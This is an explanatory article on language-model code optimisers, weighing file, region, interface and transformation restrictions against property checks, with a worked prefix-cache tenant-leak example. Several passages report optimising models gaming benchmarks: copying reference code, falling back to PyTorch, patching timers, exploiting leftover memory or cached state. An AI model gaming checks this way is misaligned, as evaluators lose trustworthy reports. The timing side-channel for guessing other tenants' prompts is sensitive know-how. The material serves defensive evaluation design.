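# Restricting a code optimiser's edits or verifying the properties of its output

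## What functional tests leave unmeasured in optimised code

A code optimiser rewrites a program so that it runs faster. Compilers have done this for decades using fixed rules. In newer optimisers, a large language model rewrites the code, a machine runs and times the result, and the model uses that feedback to try again. Much of the work concerns GPU kernels, small programs that run on a graphics processor and do one job each, such as multiplying two matrices. The same method applies to model-serving systems, the software that runs many customers' prompts through a language model and returns the answers.

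Developers usually score an optimiser on correct results and speed. Code that serves many customers also needs isolation, which means that one user's data neither reaches another user nor affects what that user receives. It must also avoid timing leaks, which occur when running time depends on secret data in a way an outsider can measure. Cryptographers avoid these leaks by writing constant-time code, whose branches and memory addresses do not depend on secrets. An optimiser can break isolation or introduce a timing leak while every answer stays correct and the speed score improves. Engineers can try to prevent this by limiting what the optimiser may edit, or they can let it edit freely and check the finished code.

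### The optimisation loop

*Kernel Forge* (2026), which presents a tool for generating GPU code, describes the typical loop. The system writes a candidate kernel, compiles and runs it, compares its output with a reference implementation, measures its speed, and uses the results to guide the next attempt. The code that runs, tests and times the candidates is called the harness. In *Correct First, Fast Second* (2026), a small model writes four candidates per turn for at most three turns. An evaluator that contains no language model tests them and ranks them by correctness, then compilation, then speed, so a broken later attempt cannot displace a working earlier one. The evaluator also kills any candidate still running after 240 seconds, because generated kernels can deadlock a GPU, and one stalled a run for 14 hours.

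*Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) reports that in one run of 40 attempts on a single problem, the harness spent roughly 79 per cent of the time compiling, running and profiling code, and the model took the other 21. The model gets back only a score and some diagnostics, according to *Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation* (2026). The search can select only on that feedback, so if two candidates give the same outputs and one runs five per cent faster, the loop keeps the faster one, whatever else differs between them.

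### Five inputs of one shape

The correctness check in this loop is usually a functional test, which runs the code on sampled inputs and compares the outputs with those of a reference. *KernelBench* (2025) is a benchmark of 250 machine-learning workloads written in PyTorch, a common programming library. It measures the share of kernels that are both correct and at least *p* times as fast as PyTorch's own version. In 2025, fewer than 15 per cent of model-written kernels were faster than PyTorch's version. By June 2026, according to Martínez and Sorensen's *The Next Frontier for AI-Generated Kernels* (2026), most frontier models easily passed most of the benchmark, and interest had moved to how fast the kernels run.

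The correctness half of that score rests on a small sample. KernelBench draws five random inputs, all of one shape (the dimensions of the arrays) and in one number format, according to Sarkar (2026), in *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*. An output *x* passes against a reference value *y* if

|*x* − *y*| ≤ *a* + *r*·|*y*|,

where *a* is an absolute tolerance and *r* a relative one. Some tolerance is unavoidable, since computers round after each addition and a different order of additions gives a slightly different sum.

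Sarkar built a set of 24 kernels, 15 of them correct and 9 with mistakes of the sort language models make when transcribing a formula, such as a missing factor of one half, a forgotten square root, or a running total that each step overwrites instead of adding to. All nine faulty kernels passed a fixed-shape test. Sarkar then varied the shapes, including awkward ones, ran 30 cases for each operation and number format, and compared the outputs with a higher-precision reference. This test caught all nine faulty kernels and passed all 15 correct ones. One faulty version of softmax, the function that turns a list of scores into proportions adding up to one, failed on rows of length 3 but worked on rows of length 256 because the mistake was in the code for leftover elements, and a row of 256 leaves none. Sarkar planted the mistakes by hand, so the experiment shows which mistakes a narrow test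 can miss but not how often a deployed model makes them.

KernelBench's tolerance of 0.0001 can accept a wrong kernel and reject a correct one. The benchmark's softmax task uses a single matrix with 393,216 columns. The outputs in each row add up to one, and for the inputs used, none can exceed about 0.000007. Martínez and Sorensen show that a kernel that writes only zeros therefore passes. On another task, the same tolerance rejects a textbook matrix multiplication whose result differs from the reference by as much as 53.5 only because it adds the terms in a different order.

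Wider sampling would fix much of this, but Martínez and Sorensen doubt it would fix enough and argue for machine-checked proofs of correctness instead. Both remedies address only the values the code returns, and some facts about code never appear in those values. *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (2026) gives a harmless example. The benchmark called for kernels in FlyDSL, a GPU language. One model, Kimi-K2.6, gave correct results for 23 operators, but FlyDSL code did most of the computation for only 10. For many of the others, the model fell back on existing library routines, which the outputs did not reveal. Similarly, an answer to a prompt doesn't show whose earlier request made it arrive quickly.

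### A cache key without the tenant

A language model first processes the whole prompt, computing intermediate results for each token (a word or part of a word), and then uses those results to write the answer token by token. The results for a token depend only on that token and the ones before it, so two prompts with the same beginning have the same results up to where they first differ. A prefix cache stores these results. When a new prompt begins like an earlier one, the server reuses the stored results and computes only the rest. This shortens the time to first token, the delay between sending a prompt and receiving the first piece of the answer.

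To find stored results the server needs a lookup key. The open-source serving system vLLM cuts the prompt into blocks, of 16 tokens by default, and gives each block a hash, a short fingerprint that in practice only identical input reproduces. Each hash also takes in the one before it:

*h*₀ = *H*(tokens of block 0), *h*ⱼ = *H*(*h*ⱼ₋₁, tokens of block *j*).

A match in prefix caching runs from the first token up to the first block that differs. vLLM's documentation page *Automatic Prefix Caching* calls the technique "almost a free lunch" that "won't change model outputs".

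The formula includes nothing that identifies the customer. Addagada (2026), in *Governing the KV Cache*, considers this omission the root cause of the leak in vLLM and two other serving engines. In vLLM, an operator can add the identity through the cache salt, an optional value included in the hash of the first block. Each later block's hash depends on the one before it, so the salt affects them all, and only requests with the same salt share cache entries.

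The difference between a hit and a miss is easy to measure under good conditions. With a shared prefix of 2,119 tokens on an NVIDIA A100 GPU, Addagada measured a time to first token of 149.6 ms for a miss and 32.8 ms for a hit. At 1,447 tokens, the figures were 104.1 ms and 38.7 ms. These come from the server's own counters, and a customer measuring over a network would see more noise. *CacheSolidarity* (Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2026) found that the gap widens with longer prefixes and larger models and narrows on faster GPUs. Under heavy load, queuing delays hide it completely. The worst case is a large model on a quiet server with long stretches of shared text.

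Suppose a serving system computes its cache key from the tenant (the customer organisation) and the prompt. An optimiser told to cut the average time to first token removes the tenant from the key. The hit rate rises because tenants now reuse one another's entries. As an illustration, if a hit cuts the time to first token from 400 ms to 100 ms, and one request in ten repeats text that only another tenant has sent, the average falls by 30 ms. The answers are the same as before, so every functional test passes and the optimiser keeps the edit. A human reviewer might also approve it, since vLLM uses this kind of key by default.

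Such an edit can improve performance considerably. Pennas and colleagues built a system that lets users share cache entries until the sharing looks suspicious. Compared with strict separation of users, it reused up to 70 per cent more of the cache and cut latency by up to 30 per cent. An optimiser that removes separation altogether should achieve gains of at least that order on the same traffic.

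Tenant B can now test guesses about tenant A's prompts by sending text that A may have sent. If the first token arrives after 100 ms, some other tenant has sent that text recently. B's own guess is cached too, so only the first attempt is informative. Guessing free text is infeasible because a block of 16 tokens from a vocabulary of 152,000 has about 10⁸³ possibilities. But business prompts often follow a template, such as a request for a numbered account's transactions in a given month. As Addagada points out, an eight-digit account number in such a template leaves at most 10⁸ candidates, and confirming one suspected number takes a single request.

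That single request may be harder to interpret than it sounds, because on Addagada's measurements a hit saves about 0.055 ms per token, so one additional matching block saves less than a millisecond. The signal is clear when the guess is a whole document, or when a long known text follows the secret field, since all of that text then hits or misses together. Even so, InputSnatch, one of three published attacks that Addagada reviews, extracted the name of a disease from structured prompts with 62 per cent success under realistic limits on time and request rate.

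### Why single runs cannot establish noninterference

The formal version of isolation is noninterference, a theory that researchers at SRI, an American research institute, developed for computer security. Let *a* stand for everything tenant A sends, *b* for everything tenant B sends, and *O*(*a*, *b*) for everything B can observe as a result. A does not interfere with B if

*O*(*a*, *b*) = *O*(*a*′, *b*) for all *a*, *a*′ and *b*.

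Noninterference means that nothing A does changes what B sees. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) presents Goguen and Meseguer's original definition, which requires that deleting A's commands leave B's observations unchanged.

That equation involves two runs, and the cache example needs both. In each case in the table, B sends the same prompt for the first time and receives the same answer, but the time to first token varies.

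| Cache key | A sent the text earlier | A sent nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Tenant and prompt | 400 ms | 400 ms |
| Prompt only | 100 ms | 400 ms |

The equation holds in the upper row and fails in the lower one, but no single cell shows a fault. B could legitimately get a first token after 100 ms by sending the same text twice, and a first token after 400 ms is an ordinary miss. The violation is the difference between the two runs. Clarkson and Schneider argue more generally that noninterference is not a property of individual traces (records of single executions), because whether the policy allows one trace depends on what other traces the system can produce. When the policy is a rule about any two runs, as it is here, the smallest evidence against it is a pair of traces. They call policies of this type 2-safety.

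A harness could compare the answers to a million prompts with the reference and still not show whether the equation holds, because the server that satisfies it and the server that violates it return the same answers. An engineer who already suspects the cache can add a single-run assertion, for instance that no request may hit an entry that another tenant created. That would catch this leak but miss influence along any other path, such as between requests that the server computes together in one batch.

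Comparing pairs of runs can also miss a leak if the comparison leaves something out. The edited server passes when *O* contains only the text of the answers, because B's text is the same with and without A's request, but it fails once *O* includes arrival times. Real arrival times jitter, however, so requiring exact equality would also fail a harmless server. *Software Verification of Hyperproperties Beyond k-Safety* (2022) likewise notes that, in programs generally, random choices alone can break the simple pairwise rule while an attacker still learns nothing secret. A practical timing test therefore has to repeat each pair many times and compare the distributions. This can provide strong evidence of a leak but cannot prove that none exists, because the equation covers every possible *a*, *a*′ and *b*, and a test tries only some of them.

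### Limiting the edits or checking the result

An edit restriction is a rule, applied before or during optimisation, that limits which files, interfaces or transformations the optimiser may use. In the cache example, the operator could put the key computation in a file that the optimiser cannot write to, expose the cache through an approved interface that always adds the tenant, or admit only changes from a fixed list, none of which alters a lookup key. Any of these rules would prevent the version without the tenant from becoming a candidate. Kernel optimisers already run with some parts held constant. In *KernelArc* (2026), the search changes the kernel source, while the agent harness, guard and launcher stay fixed.

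The alternative is to let the optimiser rewrite the key and rely on a property check, which is a test, analysis or proof that the finished code has a named property. Here the harness could send B's prompt with and without an earlier request from A, and reject the candidate if the times to first token differ by more than noise explains. An analysis tool could instead trace the source code to determine whether anything A sends can influence B's lookup. Such a check can run once at the end or inside the loop alongside the functional test. *Ave* (2026) runs its checks inside the loop, though for other properties. It keeps the fastest candidate that passes both its unit tests and a set of automatic checks on how data flows through the kernel.

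## Limiting the files and interfaces an optimiser may touch

The simplest edit restriction is a list of files that the optimiser may write to. If the code that separates tenants is in files outside the list, the optimiser can't weaken it, however much time that would save. The operator can enforce this restriction without a definition of isolation or a tool for finding timing leaks.

Limiting which files an optimiser may edit also protects properties that nobody has written down. For example, a serving system's login code might take equally long to reject an access key whether its first or last character is wrong, so that an attacker cannot work out the key one character at a time. If the engineer who wrote the code has left and no test or comment mentions this precaution, property checks would probably miss an optimiser replacing the comparison with a faster one, because someone has to name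 a property before a tool can check it. Making the file read-only would prevent the change.

### Read-only files

The operating system can enforce such a list if the optimiser runs under an account that cannot write anywhere else. *CUDA Agent* (2026) trains a language model to write kernels for NVIDIA GPUs. The language model rewrites one model file and adds kernel source files, while file permissions protect the scripts that check correctness and measure speed. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026) is a benchmark in which language models improve the code of other AI agents. Its harness also stores every version, so an auditor can trace each change.

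Written instructions to the model are no substitute for enforced limits. In *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness*, Tam, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) give their kernel-writing agent five integrity rules, including a ban on tampering with timers, but they don't count these rules as enforcement. They rely on code inspection and run-time safeguards instead.

Preventing an optimiser from editing the test harness seems to sacrifice little speed. With the harness scripts protected, CUDA Agent produced kernels that passed KernelBench's five-input test on 98.8 per cent of the 250 tasks and ran on average 2.11 times as fast as the output of PyTorch's own compiler. Under a longer set of restrictions, Tam and colleagues' best configuration beat standard PyTorch on 47 of 50 whole-network tasks. These results are weaker evidence about the effect of locking tenant-separation code. An optimiser loses no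 legitimate speed gains when it cannot edit the timing code, but tenant-separation code runs on every request, so locking it may rule out some.

File permissions also protect only what is on disk. A candidate that runs in the same process as the protected code can often change that code's behaviour in memory. In Python, one module can replace a function in another with a single assignment, without changing any file. Tam and colleagues therefore reject candidates that patch the timing functions, the reference model or the evaluation code. Some candidates had also tried to change numerical settings that apply to the whole process, which can fake a speedup by lowering precision or slowing the reference down. The harness therefore restores these settings before it times the reference. A serving system could avoid the problem by running the optimised code in a separate process from the code that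 identifies tenants, but it would then have to pass data between the two.

### Marked regions inside a file

Restricting edits by file is too coarse when performance code and sensitive code share a file. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind optimiser that edits only marked regions. An engineer puts a pair of special comments around each block that may change, and the rest of the program forms a fixed skeleton that calls those blocks. The language model proposes each edit as a passage to find and its replacement.

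Markers restrict edits only if software outside the model enforces them. *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) uses similar comments, but its prompt instructs the model to put new markers around any unmarked code it changes, so the markers record edits but don't restrict them.

AlphaEvolve's work on Borg, the software that assigns computing jobs to machines in Google's data centres, shows how much a well-placed boundary can guarantee. AlphaEvolve rewrote only the function that scores each machine for a waiting job. Let *c* be the job's processor requirement divided by the machine's free processor capacity, and *m* the same ratio for memory. The function it found is

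score = −(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*),

and Borg prefers machines with high scores. The sum *m*/*c* + *c*/*m* is smallest when *c* = *m*, so the function favours machines where the job would use up processor and memory in equal proportion and leave neither stranded. Before any scoring, Borg removes the machines that cannot run the job. A bad function could waste capacity but could not send a job to an unsuitable machine, and for this reason Novikov and colleagues call the decisions "effectively correct by construction". Google deployed the function across its fleet, where it recovers 0.7 per cent of computing resources on average.

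This boundary limits information as well as actions. The function receives four numbers and returns one, so it cannot use a customer's name or data unless it has another way to read the machine's memory.

The same design worked for a matrix-multiplication kernel used to train Google's Gemini models. AlphaEvolve rewrote the rule for cutting a large multiplication into smaller tiles, but did not change the multiplication itself. The kernel ran 23 per cent faster on average, and Gemini's training time fell by 1 per cent.

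AlphaEvolve has also worked without such a boundary, when Novikov and colleagues let it edit compiler-generated code for FlashAttention, a widely used kernel for the attention step in language models. These edits could change the arithmetic, so the team tested every edit on random inputs, and human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs. The kernel ran 32 per cent faster.

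Letting an optimiser edit only a small part of the code can also make its search less effective. In a search for faster matrix-multiplication algorithms, AlphaEvolve did worse when it could change only the loss function (the formula that the evolving algorithm tries to minimise) than when it could edit the whole file. Google now sells access to AlphaEvolve, and the Google Cloud guide *Define the search space and decision variables* recommends putting as many hard constraints as possible into fixed code. But it warns that if the editable block is too narrow, only a parameter search is left, which simpler tools could do.

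Two details of the commercial version matter for tenant separation. According to Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference*, the model's prompt contains only the editable block by default, so the model cannot tell what the surrounding code requires of that block. Google Cloud has also not yet validated optimising several blocks at once, according to its *Use AlphaEvolve*, which makes it hard to let the optimiser edit small pieces of a cache while keeping the code between them fixed.

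Markers control where the model writes but not what the new code calls, so limiting calls requires a separate rule. Google Cloud's guide suggests fixing the choice of library by importing it outside the editable block, but Python also allows imports inside the block, so the model can still import a different library there.

### Lists of allowed interfaces

Kernel benchmarks need rules about which functions the submitted code may call, because a model can otherwise earn the reward for a fast, correct kernel by calling PyTorch's existing routine instead of writing one. The same kind of rule could stop optimised serving code from opening files or reading the cache directly, though the violations it catches depend on where the operator applies it.

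The crudest way to limit what an optimiser may use is to search its code for forbidden text. In *Kevin* (2025), another system that trains a model to write GPU kernels, the model at first copied the PyTorch reference. It also wrapped broken kernels in error handling that fell back to PyTorch, and wrote empty classes that inherited the reference's behaviour. The developers responded by giving zero reward to any kernel containing `torch.nn`, `try`, `except` or `pass`. Such rules can reject legitimate code, since error handling has proper uses and a plain search for "pass" would match a comment about a two-pass algorithm. They can also miss forbidden code, since a program can assemble a forbidden name from harmless pieces while it runs.

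A parser turns code into a syntax tree, which lets a check distinguish a function call from a comment. Tam and colleagues inspect each candidate's tree before compiling it. They reject the candidate if it defines no GPU kernel of its own, hands all of the reference's operations to existing libraries, overwrites its inputs, or moves work to a background thread that the timer doesn't cover.

The tree doesn't show which code will run. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) lists six kinds of cheating, including kernels that the program defines but never calls, kernels whose result it ignores, and optimised branches that never execute. To counter these, it combines reachability analysis, which traces which code a program can reach from its starting point, with a second language model as judge. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a benchmark that compares kernels with the limits of the hardware,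 also has a language model review every submission before it runs, to catch patterns such as unauthorised file access that simple rules miss.

A check on compiled code can use its linked symbols. A compiled file lists the outside functions it needs by name, and the linker connects each name to an actual function. Comparing this list with an approved one catches forbidden calls even if the source code disguises them. The check misses functions that the program looks up by name while running, and it doesn't work for ordinary Python code, which has no such list.

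Rules can also be enforced at run time. CUDA Agent blocks PyTorch's ready-made functions while a candidate executes, so any call to them fails however the source code is written. *CANN Bench* (2026), a benchmark for kernels on Huawei's Ascend chips, gives credit for speed only if the evaluator can observe the submitted kernel running on the chip. It still permits the low-level building blocks that a legitimate kernel needs. A run-time rule covers only calls made while it is active, so a block used only in testing can miss a branch that only production traffic triggers. If the rule runs in the same process as the candidate, the candidate may be able to disable it.

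Benchmark developers wrote these lists to stop faked kernels. A list meant to separate tenants would have to cover every way data can pass from one request to another, including global variables, shared memory and files. Many of these are ordinary language features with no function name to forbid.

### Intel's fixed harness

Spoczynski, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *Xe-Forge*, argue that keeping the benchmarking harness fixed is a stronger safeguard than forbidding code patterns. Their system, built at Intel, starts from a working kernel in Triton, a GPU language based on Python, and uses a language model to speed it up for Intel GPUs. The harness is separate software. According to the paper, the language model may change only the kernel's body and the list of settings to try, such as tile sizes.

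An analysis step identifies possible improvements and assigns each to one of nine stages:

1. restructuring the algorithm
2. open-ended ideas that fit no other stage
3. removing unnecessary numerical precision
4. merging kernels
5. improving memory access
6. replacing hand-written address calculations with Triton's own
7. reusing data across loop iterations
8. tuning for Intel's hardware
9. searching over the remaining settings.

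The system skips stages for which the analysis found nothing. The model gets up to five attempts at each remaining stage. An attempt succeeds if the code parses, contains the required parts, matches the original kernel's outputs and runs faster. If every attempt fails, the kernel moves to the next stage unchanged.

Spoczynski and colleagues tested the system on 97 KernelBench kernels, each combining several operations, with GPT-5.4 as the language model. The geometric mean speedup over standard PyTorch was 1.17 times, and 67 per cent of the kernels improved. Nine ran more than five times as fast as the better of PyTorch and its compiler, and the best ran 82 times as fast. A minority were slower, mostly convolution kernels at 0.5 to 0.8 times the baseline speed. All of them passed the output comparison.

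A list of forbidden patterns has to anticipate every way of faking a kernel. With a fixed harness, the model cannot write the code that calls the kernel, so it has no place to put a disguised call to PyTorch. It cannot put one in the Triton kernel body, which runs on the GPU and cannot call PyTorch. Spoczynski and colleagues conclude that the separation "eliminates the evasion surface entirely". The reasoning is sound for this kind of cheating, but it rests on the design, not on a trial with a model that was trying to cheat.

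Some of the stages don't fit the boundary as described. For example, one open-ended idea in the paper is to compute statistics about the network's weights once and keep them for later calls. A Triton kernel doesn't normally keep values between calls, so this would ordinarily mean changing the Python code that launches it, as merging kernels usually does. The area the model can edit may therefore be wider than the kernel body. Storing weight statistics is harmless because the weights are the same for every customer, but stored results computed from one customer's prompt could affect another customer's results.

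A protected harness can still contain meaningless tasks. One of the largest gains, 62-fold, came on Gemm_Max_Subtract_GELU. This appears to be the KernelBench task that Tam and colleagues excluded from their own evaluation because its correct output is always zero.

### The revised KernelBench

In *KernelBench v0.1*, Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab also strengthened its benchmark's harness and added a guideline for recognising impossible speeds. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices takes about 2 × 4,096³, or 137 billion, operations. An NVIDIA H100 GPU can perform at most about 990 trillion per second in the relevant number format, so the arithmetic takes at least 0.138 ms. Moving the data takes at least 0.029 ms but can overlap with the arithmetic, so the minimum total time is 0.138 ms. If a kernel finishes sooner, something is wrong, whichever files the model edited.

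The lab also enlarged tasks that had finished in microseconds, where launching the kernel took up much of the measured time. The running time of ReLU, a simple operation, rose from 0.013 ms to 6.97 ms. Testers can now draw inputs from several probability distributions, although the normal distribution remains the default.

Another change concerned recurrent networks, which carry information from one step to the next. Some of the original tasks kept that information in internal buffers, where it could persist between calls. The new version passes it in as an input and returns it as an output. A serving system could protect tenants the same way, because fixed code can control whose data goes where only if the data passes through it.

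One cheat on the lab's list needs no access to the harness. The kernel does no work and returns a block of memory that still holds the reference's correct answer. Tam and colleagues block this by keeping the reference output in use until the comparison is over, so the candidate cannot be given the same memory. On a shared server, a kernel that fails to fill its whole output could similarly return data left in memory by the previous request, which may have come from another tenant. Making the cache and login code read-only would not prevent this isolation failure.

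Stricter harnesses have reduced reported gains. *CompoundingKernel* (2026) cites a re-evaluation in which the best model's KernelBench result fell from 1.43 to 0.88 times the reference speed. It also reports that SOL-ExecBench rejected 14.5 per cent of its own agents' submissions as cheating. The Scaling Intelligence Lab considers robust scoring an open problem because new exploits appear after each fix, and it advises developers to inspect high-scoring kernels by hand.

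### The tenant key under a file list

In the prefix-cache example, an optimiser cut the average time to first token by removing the tenant from the lookup key. A list of files the optimiser may touch can handle the cache in three ways.

| What the optimiser may edit | Removing the tenant from the key | Legitimate cache improvements |
|---|---|---|
| The whole cache file | Allowed | All available |
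| No part of the cache file | Blocked | All lost |
| Everything except the key function | Blocked | Most available |

If the optimiser may edit the cache's file, it can make the insecure change to the key function along with any other edit. Making the whole file read-only prevents that change, but also stops the optimiser from choosing better entries to discard when memory is full, packing the stored results more tightly or copying them faster. Moving the key function into its own read-only file looks like a good compromise, and it does prevent that particular edit.

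Protecting the cache lookup doesn't stop the optimiser from building another cache. If the optimiser may edit the code that receives requests, it can add a table of recent prompts and their stored results, and search that table before calling the protected lookup. If the table doesn't record which tenant each entry belongs to, it gives the same speedup as changing the key did. Optimisers come up with caches on their own. SOL-ExecBench found agents that saved state from one run to the next to exploit the repeated runs in its timing loop.

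The protected function may also depend on code that the optimiser can edit. The key comes from a hash function *H*, which might be in a general utility file. If the optimiser replaces *H* with a faster function that produces shorter fingerprints, two tenants' prompts can produce the same key, even though the key function still includes the tenant. A test with a few thousand prompts might never produce such a collision.

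Let *F* be the fixed code, *E* the editable code, and *F*[*E*] the program they form together. A restriction guarantees a property only if

*F*[*E*] has the property for every *E* that the rules permit.

The property must depend only on code outside the editable area. Borg meets this condition for the property that each job goes to a machine able to run it, because no scoring function can restore a machine that Borg has removed from consideration. A read-only key function does not meet it for isolation.

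Strict noninterference may depend on more than the key, even before an optimiser changes any code. If tenants share a fixed amount of cache memory, heavy traffic from tenant A pushes out tenant B's entries, and B waits 400 ms for a first token instead of 100 ms. To prevent this, the fixed code must also give each tenant its own share of the memory.

An engineer could copy Borg's design. Fixed code would compute keys, look up entries and enforce each tenant's share. The optimiser would write only a function that receives the age, size and use count of one tenant's entries and returns a score for each, and the fixed code would discard the entry with the lowest score. If that function has no memory between calls and no other access to the server, it cannot mix tenants' entries. The optimiser could still improve how the cache chooses which entries to keep, but it could not redesign how the cache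 stores and copies data. To divide the code this way, the engineer has to know that isolation depends on the keys, the memory shares and anything that outlasts a request. A file list can protect the access-key comparison without that analysis only because the whole precaution is inside one function.

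## Limiting the kinds of transformation an optimiser may apply

A file list protects code only if an engineer has classified it correctly. An operator can instead limit the kinds of change an optimiser may make throughout the program. A transformation class is a fixed set of code changes, each with a condition under which it is allowed. For example, an optimiser may swap two nested loops only if no iteration would then run before another whose result it needs.

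The optimiser only names a change and where to apply it. Separate software checks that the condition for the change is met and writes the new code. In Intel's Xe-Forge, the language model writes the new kernel itself at each of the nine stages, so the stages are not a transformation class in this sense.

### One proof for each kind of step

The case for transformation classes is a short induction. Let *P* be a property of programs, such as returning the same results as the original. The argument needs one premise about the class:

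for every program *p* and every transformation *t* in the class, if *p* has *P* and *t*'s condition holds for *p*, then *t*(*p*) has *P*.

Suppose the original program *p*₀ has *P*, and the optimiser produces *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ, each from the one before by an allowed transformation. By the premise, *p*₁ has *P* because *p*₀ does, *p*₂ has *P* because *p*₁ does, and so on up to *p*ₙ, however large *n* is.

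The argument assumes nothing about the optimiser, so it holds for a random search, a language model rewarded only for speed, or a model that is trying to break the program. Developers prove the premise once for each transformation, and the proof also covers programs written later.

The longer a search runs, the more likely a functional test is to pass at least one faulty candidate. Suppose a test passes one faulty candidate in a hundred, with independent errors. If the search produces 300 faulty candidates, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. The search then keeps the fastest candidate that passed, which may be a faulty one because code that skips necessary work can run faster. If the optimiser is instead restricted to a class of transformations, all 300 faulty proposals are rejected.

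The property that each transformation preserves must not weaken when transformations are repeated. Keeping outputs within 0.0001 of the previous version's doesn't meet this requirement, because after 20 steps they could be 0.002 away from the original's. Rules for numerical code therefore either forbid changes that affect rounding or treat numbers as exact and ignore rounding.

### Loop transformations in ComPilot

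*Agentic Auto-Scheduling* (Merouani, Kara Bernou and Baghdadi, 2025) describes ComPilot, a system that uses a language model to speed up nested loops on ordinary processors. The model may combine only nine transformations: interchange (swapping nested loops), fusion (merging neighbouring loops), two- and three-dimensional tiling (cutting the work into blocks that fit in the processor's cache), running iterations in parallel, unrolling, reversal, shifting and skewing. It writes short commands such as `Tile2D(L1, L2, 32, 32)`, which cuts the loops at depths 1 and 2 into blocks of 32 by 32.

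A compiler called Tiramisu decides whether a proposal is legal, using dependence analysis. Two iterations depend on each other if both access the same memory location and at least one of them writes to it. Their order then matters, so a transformation is legal only if it keeps every such pair in its original order. The following small loop, which computes a running total down each column of a table, shows how this works:

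```
for (i = 1; i < n; i++)
  for (j = 0; j < m; j++)
    A[i][j] = A[i-1][j] + B[i][j];
```

Iteration (*i*, *j*) reads the value that iteration (*i* − 1, *j*) wrote. The distance between them is (1, 0), meaning one step of the outer loop and none of the inner loop.

Suppose the model proposes `Parallelize(L0)`, which runs the iterations of the outer loop at the same time. If a column of B contains 1, 2, 3 and A starts at zero, the correct totals are 1, 3, 6. When all the rows start together, each may read a zero from the row above, which gives 1, 2, 3. The proposal breaks a dependence, so Tiramisu rejects it and the model gets a message that the proposal was illegal.

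The model might then propose `Interchange(L0, L1)` followed by `Parallelize(L0)`. After the swap, the loop over columns is on the outside and the distance becomes (0, 1). An interchange is legal if the first non-zero number in every distance is still positive, as it is here. A distance of (1, −1) would become (−1, 1), making the swap illegal. The columns don't depend on one another, so they can run in parallel. Tiramisu accepts the proposal, generates the code, runs it and returns the measured speedup to the model. The speedup could be disappointing, because C stores tables row by row and going down the columns means jumping between distant places in memory.

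The legality check matters because the model is often wrong. Merouani and colleagues print the model's analysis of a kernel called doitgen, which wrongly says that the outermost loop could run in parallel. Every iteration of that loop uses the same scratch row, so parallel iterations would overwrite one another's partial results. In ComPilot, the check rejects a proposal that contains such a mistake, so only that proposal is wasted.

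Merouani and colleagues tested ComPilot with Gemini 2.0 Flash on a 24-core machine. They used PolyBench, a set of 30 numerical kernels, each in five data sizes, for a total of 150 instances. A single run of 30 proposals typically gave a geometric mean speedup of 2.66 times over the original code, and the best of five runs gave 3.54 times. A few very large gains pull these means up. In single runs, half the instances had speedups below 1.24 times, while a tenth had speedups above 23 times.

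Only 36.1 per cent of the proposals ran, while 31.4 per cent were malformed and 32.5 per cent broke a dependence. On cholesky, durbin and ludcmp, three kernels with complicated dependences, fewer than 5 per cent ran and the code hardly got faster. Merouani and colleagues suspect that these kernels need transformations missing from the list, such as splitting one loop into several. Pluto, an established automatic loop optimiser with a richer set of transformations, beat ComPilot on cholesky, which supports their explanation.

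Over all 150 instances, however, ComPilot's best-of-five code was 2.94 times as fast as Pluto's. Much of that lead came from cases where Pluto made the code slower than the original. If a user keeps the original code in those cases, ComPilot's lead shrinks to 1.78 times. On the largest data sizes, Pluto was faster even without this correction. Pluto uses a formula to predict which code will be fast, whereas ComPilot measures the code's speed. When Merouani and colleagues withheld the measurements and legality messages from the model, ComPilot's single-run speedup fell from 2.66 to 2.01.

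They also tried eight language models. After 25 proposals, speedups ranged from 1.73 with Codestral to 2.63 with o3-mini. The choice of model affected the speedup but not the guarantee, as the induction implies.

The guarantee depends on Tiramisu having no bugs. Some proposals crashed the compiler, which is harmless in itself but shows that a language model will send the compiler inputs its developers didn't foresee. If the legality check wrongly accepted a transformation that skipped some of the work, the search would probably keep it because the resulting code would be fast.

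### The same task with free rewriting

Merouani and colleagues also tested the model without the restriction, asking it to rewrite the C code directly and accepting a rewrite if its output matched the original's on PolyBench's default input. After 25 attempts, the speedups were 14 to 16 per cent lower than ComPilot's with both Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o. Free rewriting also used about 5.3 times as many tokens, because a whole program is longer than a list of commands.

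When run again on random inputs, 17.9 per cent of the accepted rewrites gave wrong outputs, as did 17.6 per cent of those that had made the code faster. Some of the speedup credited to unrestricted rewriting may therefore come from broken programs.

In this experiment, restricting the model produced faster code as well as correct code. This is good evidence about the tools Merouani and colleagues used, but it may not carry over to current kernel optimisers. A single default input is a weak test, weaker even than KernelBench's five. The task also suits the restriction, because compiler researchers have spent decades working out which transformations help loops on ordinary processors. The models date from 2024 and early 2025. CUDA Agent's 2026 results come from a model that writes GPU kernels freely. They cannot be compared with ComPilot's because the code and hardware differ, but they make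 it risky to assume that free rewriting still performs worse.

### Carrying a proof into a GPU kernel

ComPilot relies on the compiler to apply each transformation correctly. *Source-to-Source Transformations for GPU Code Generation* (De Castelnau, 2026), a master's thesis at EPFL, describes OptiGPU, a system that turns a simple CPU program into an optimised GPU kernel and rechecks a proof after every step.

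The programmer first writes the simple program and proves it correct. For a function that sums an array, for example, the programmer writes a contract stating that the function receives an array of *N* numbers, may read it, and returns their total. An annotation on the loop states that after *i* rounds the variable `sum` holds the total of the first *i* elements. A checker confirms that this is true before the first round and that each round keeps it true, so after *N* rounds `sum` holds the total of the whole array.

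The programmer then writes a script of transformations. Some are standard loop changes, such as tiling and fusion. Others move work to the GPU, divide it among threads, copy data into the GPU's fast shared memory, or add barriers, which are points where threads wait for one another. Each transformation rewrites the proof together with the code, and the checker verifies the result before the next step. If a faulty transformation produced incorrect code, the proof should no longer match the code, and the checker should reject the result. The programmer therefore has to trust the checker, its rules and the final translation into CUDA (NVIDIA's GPU language), but not the individual transformations. When the automatic rewriting of the proof fails, the programmer can add the missing steps by hand.

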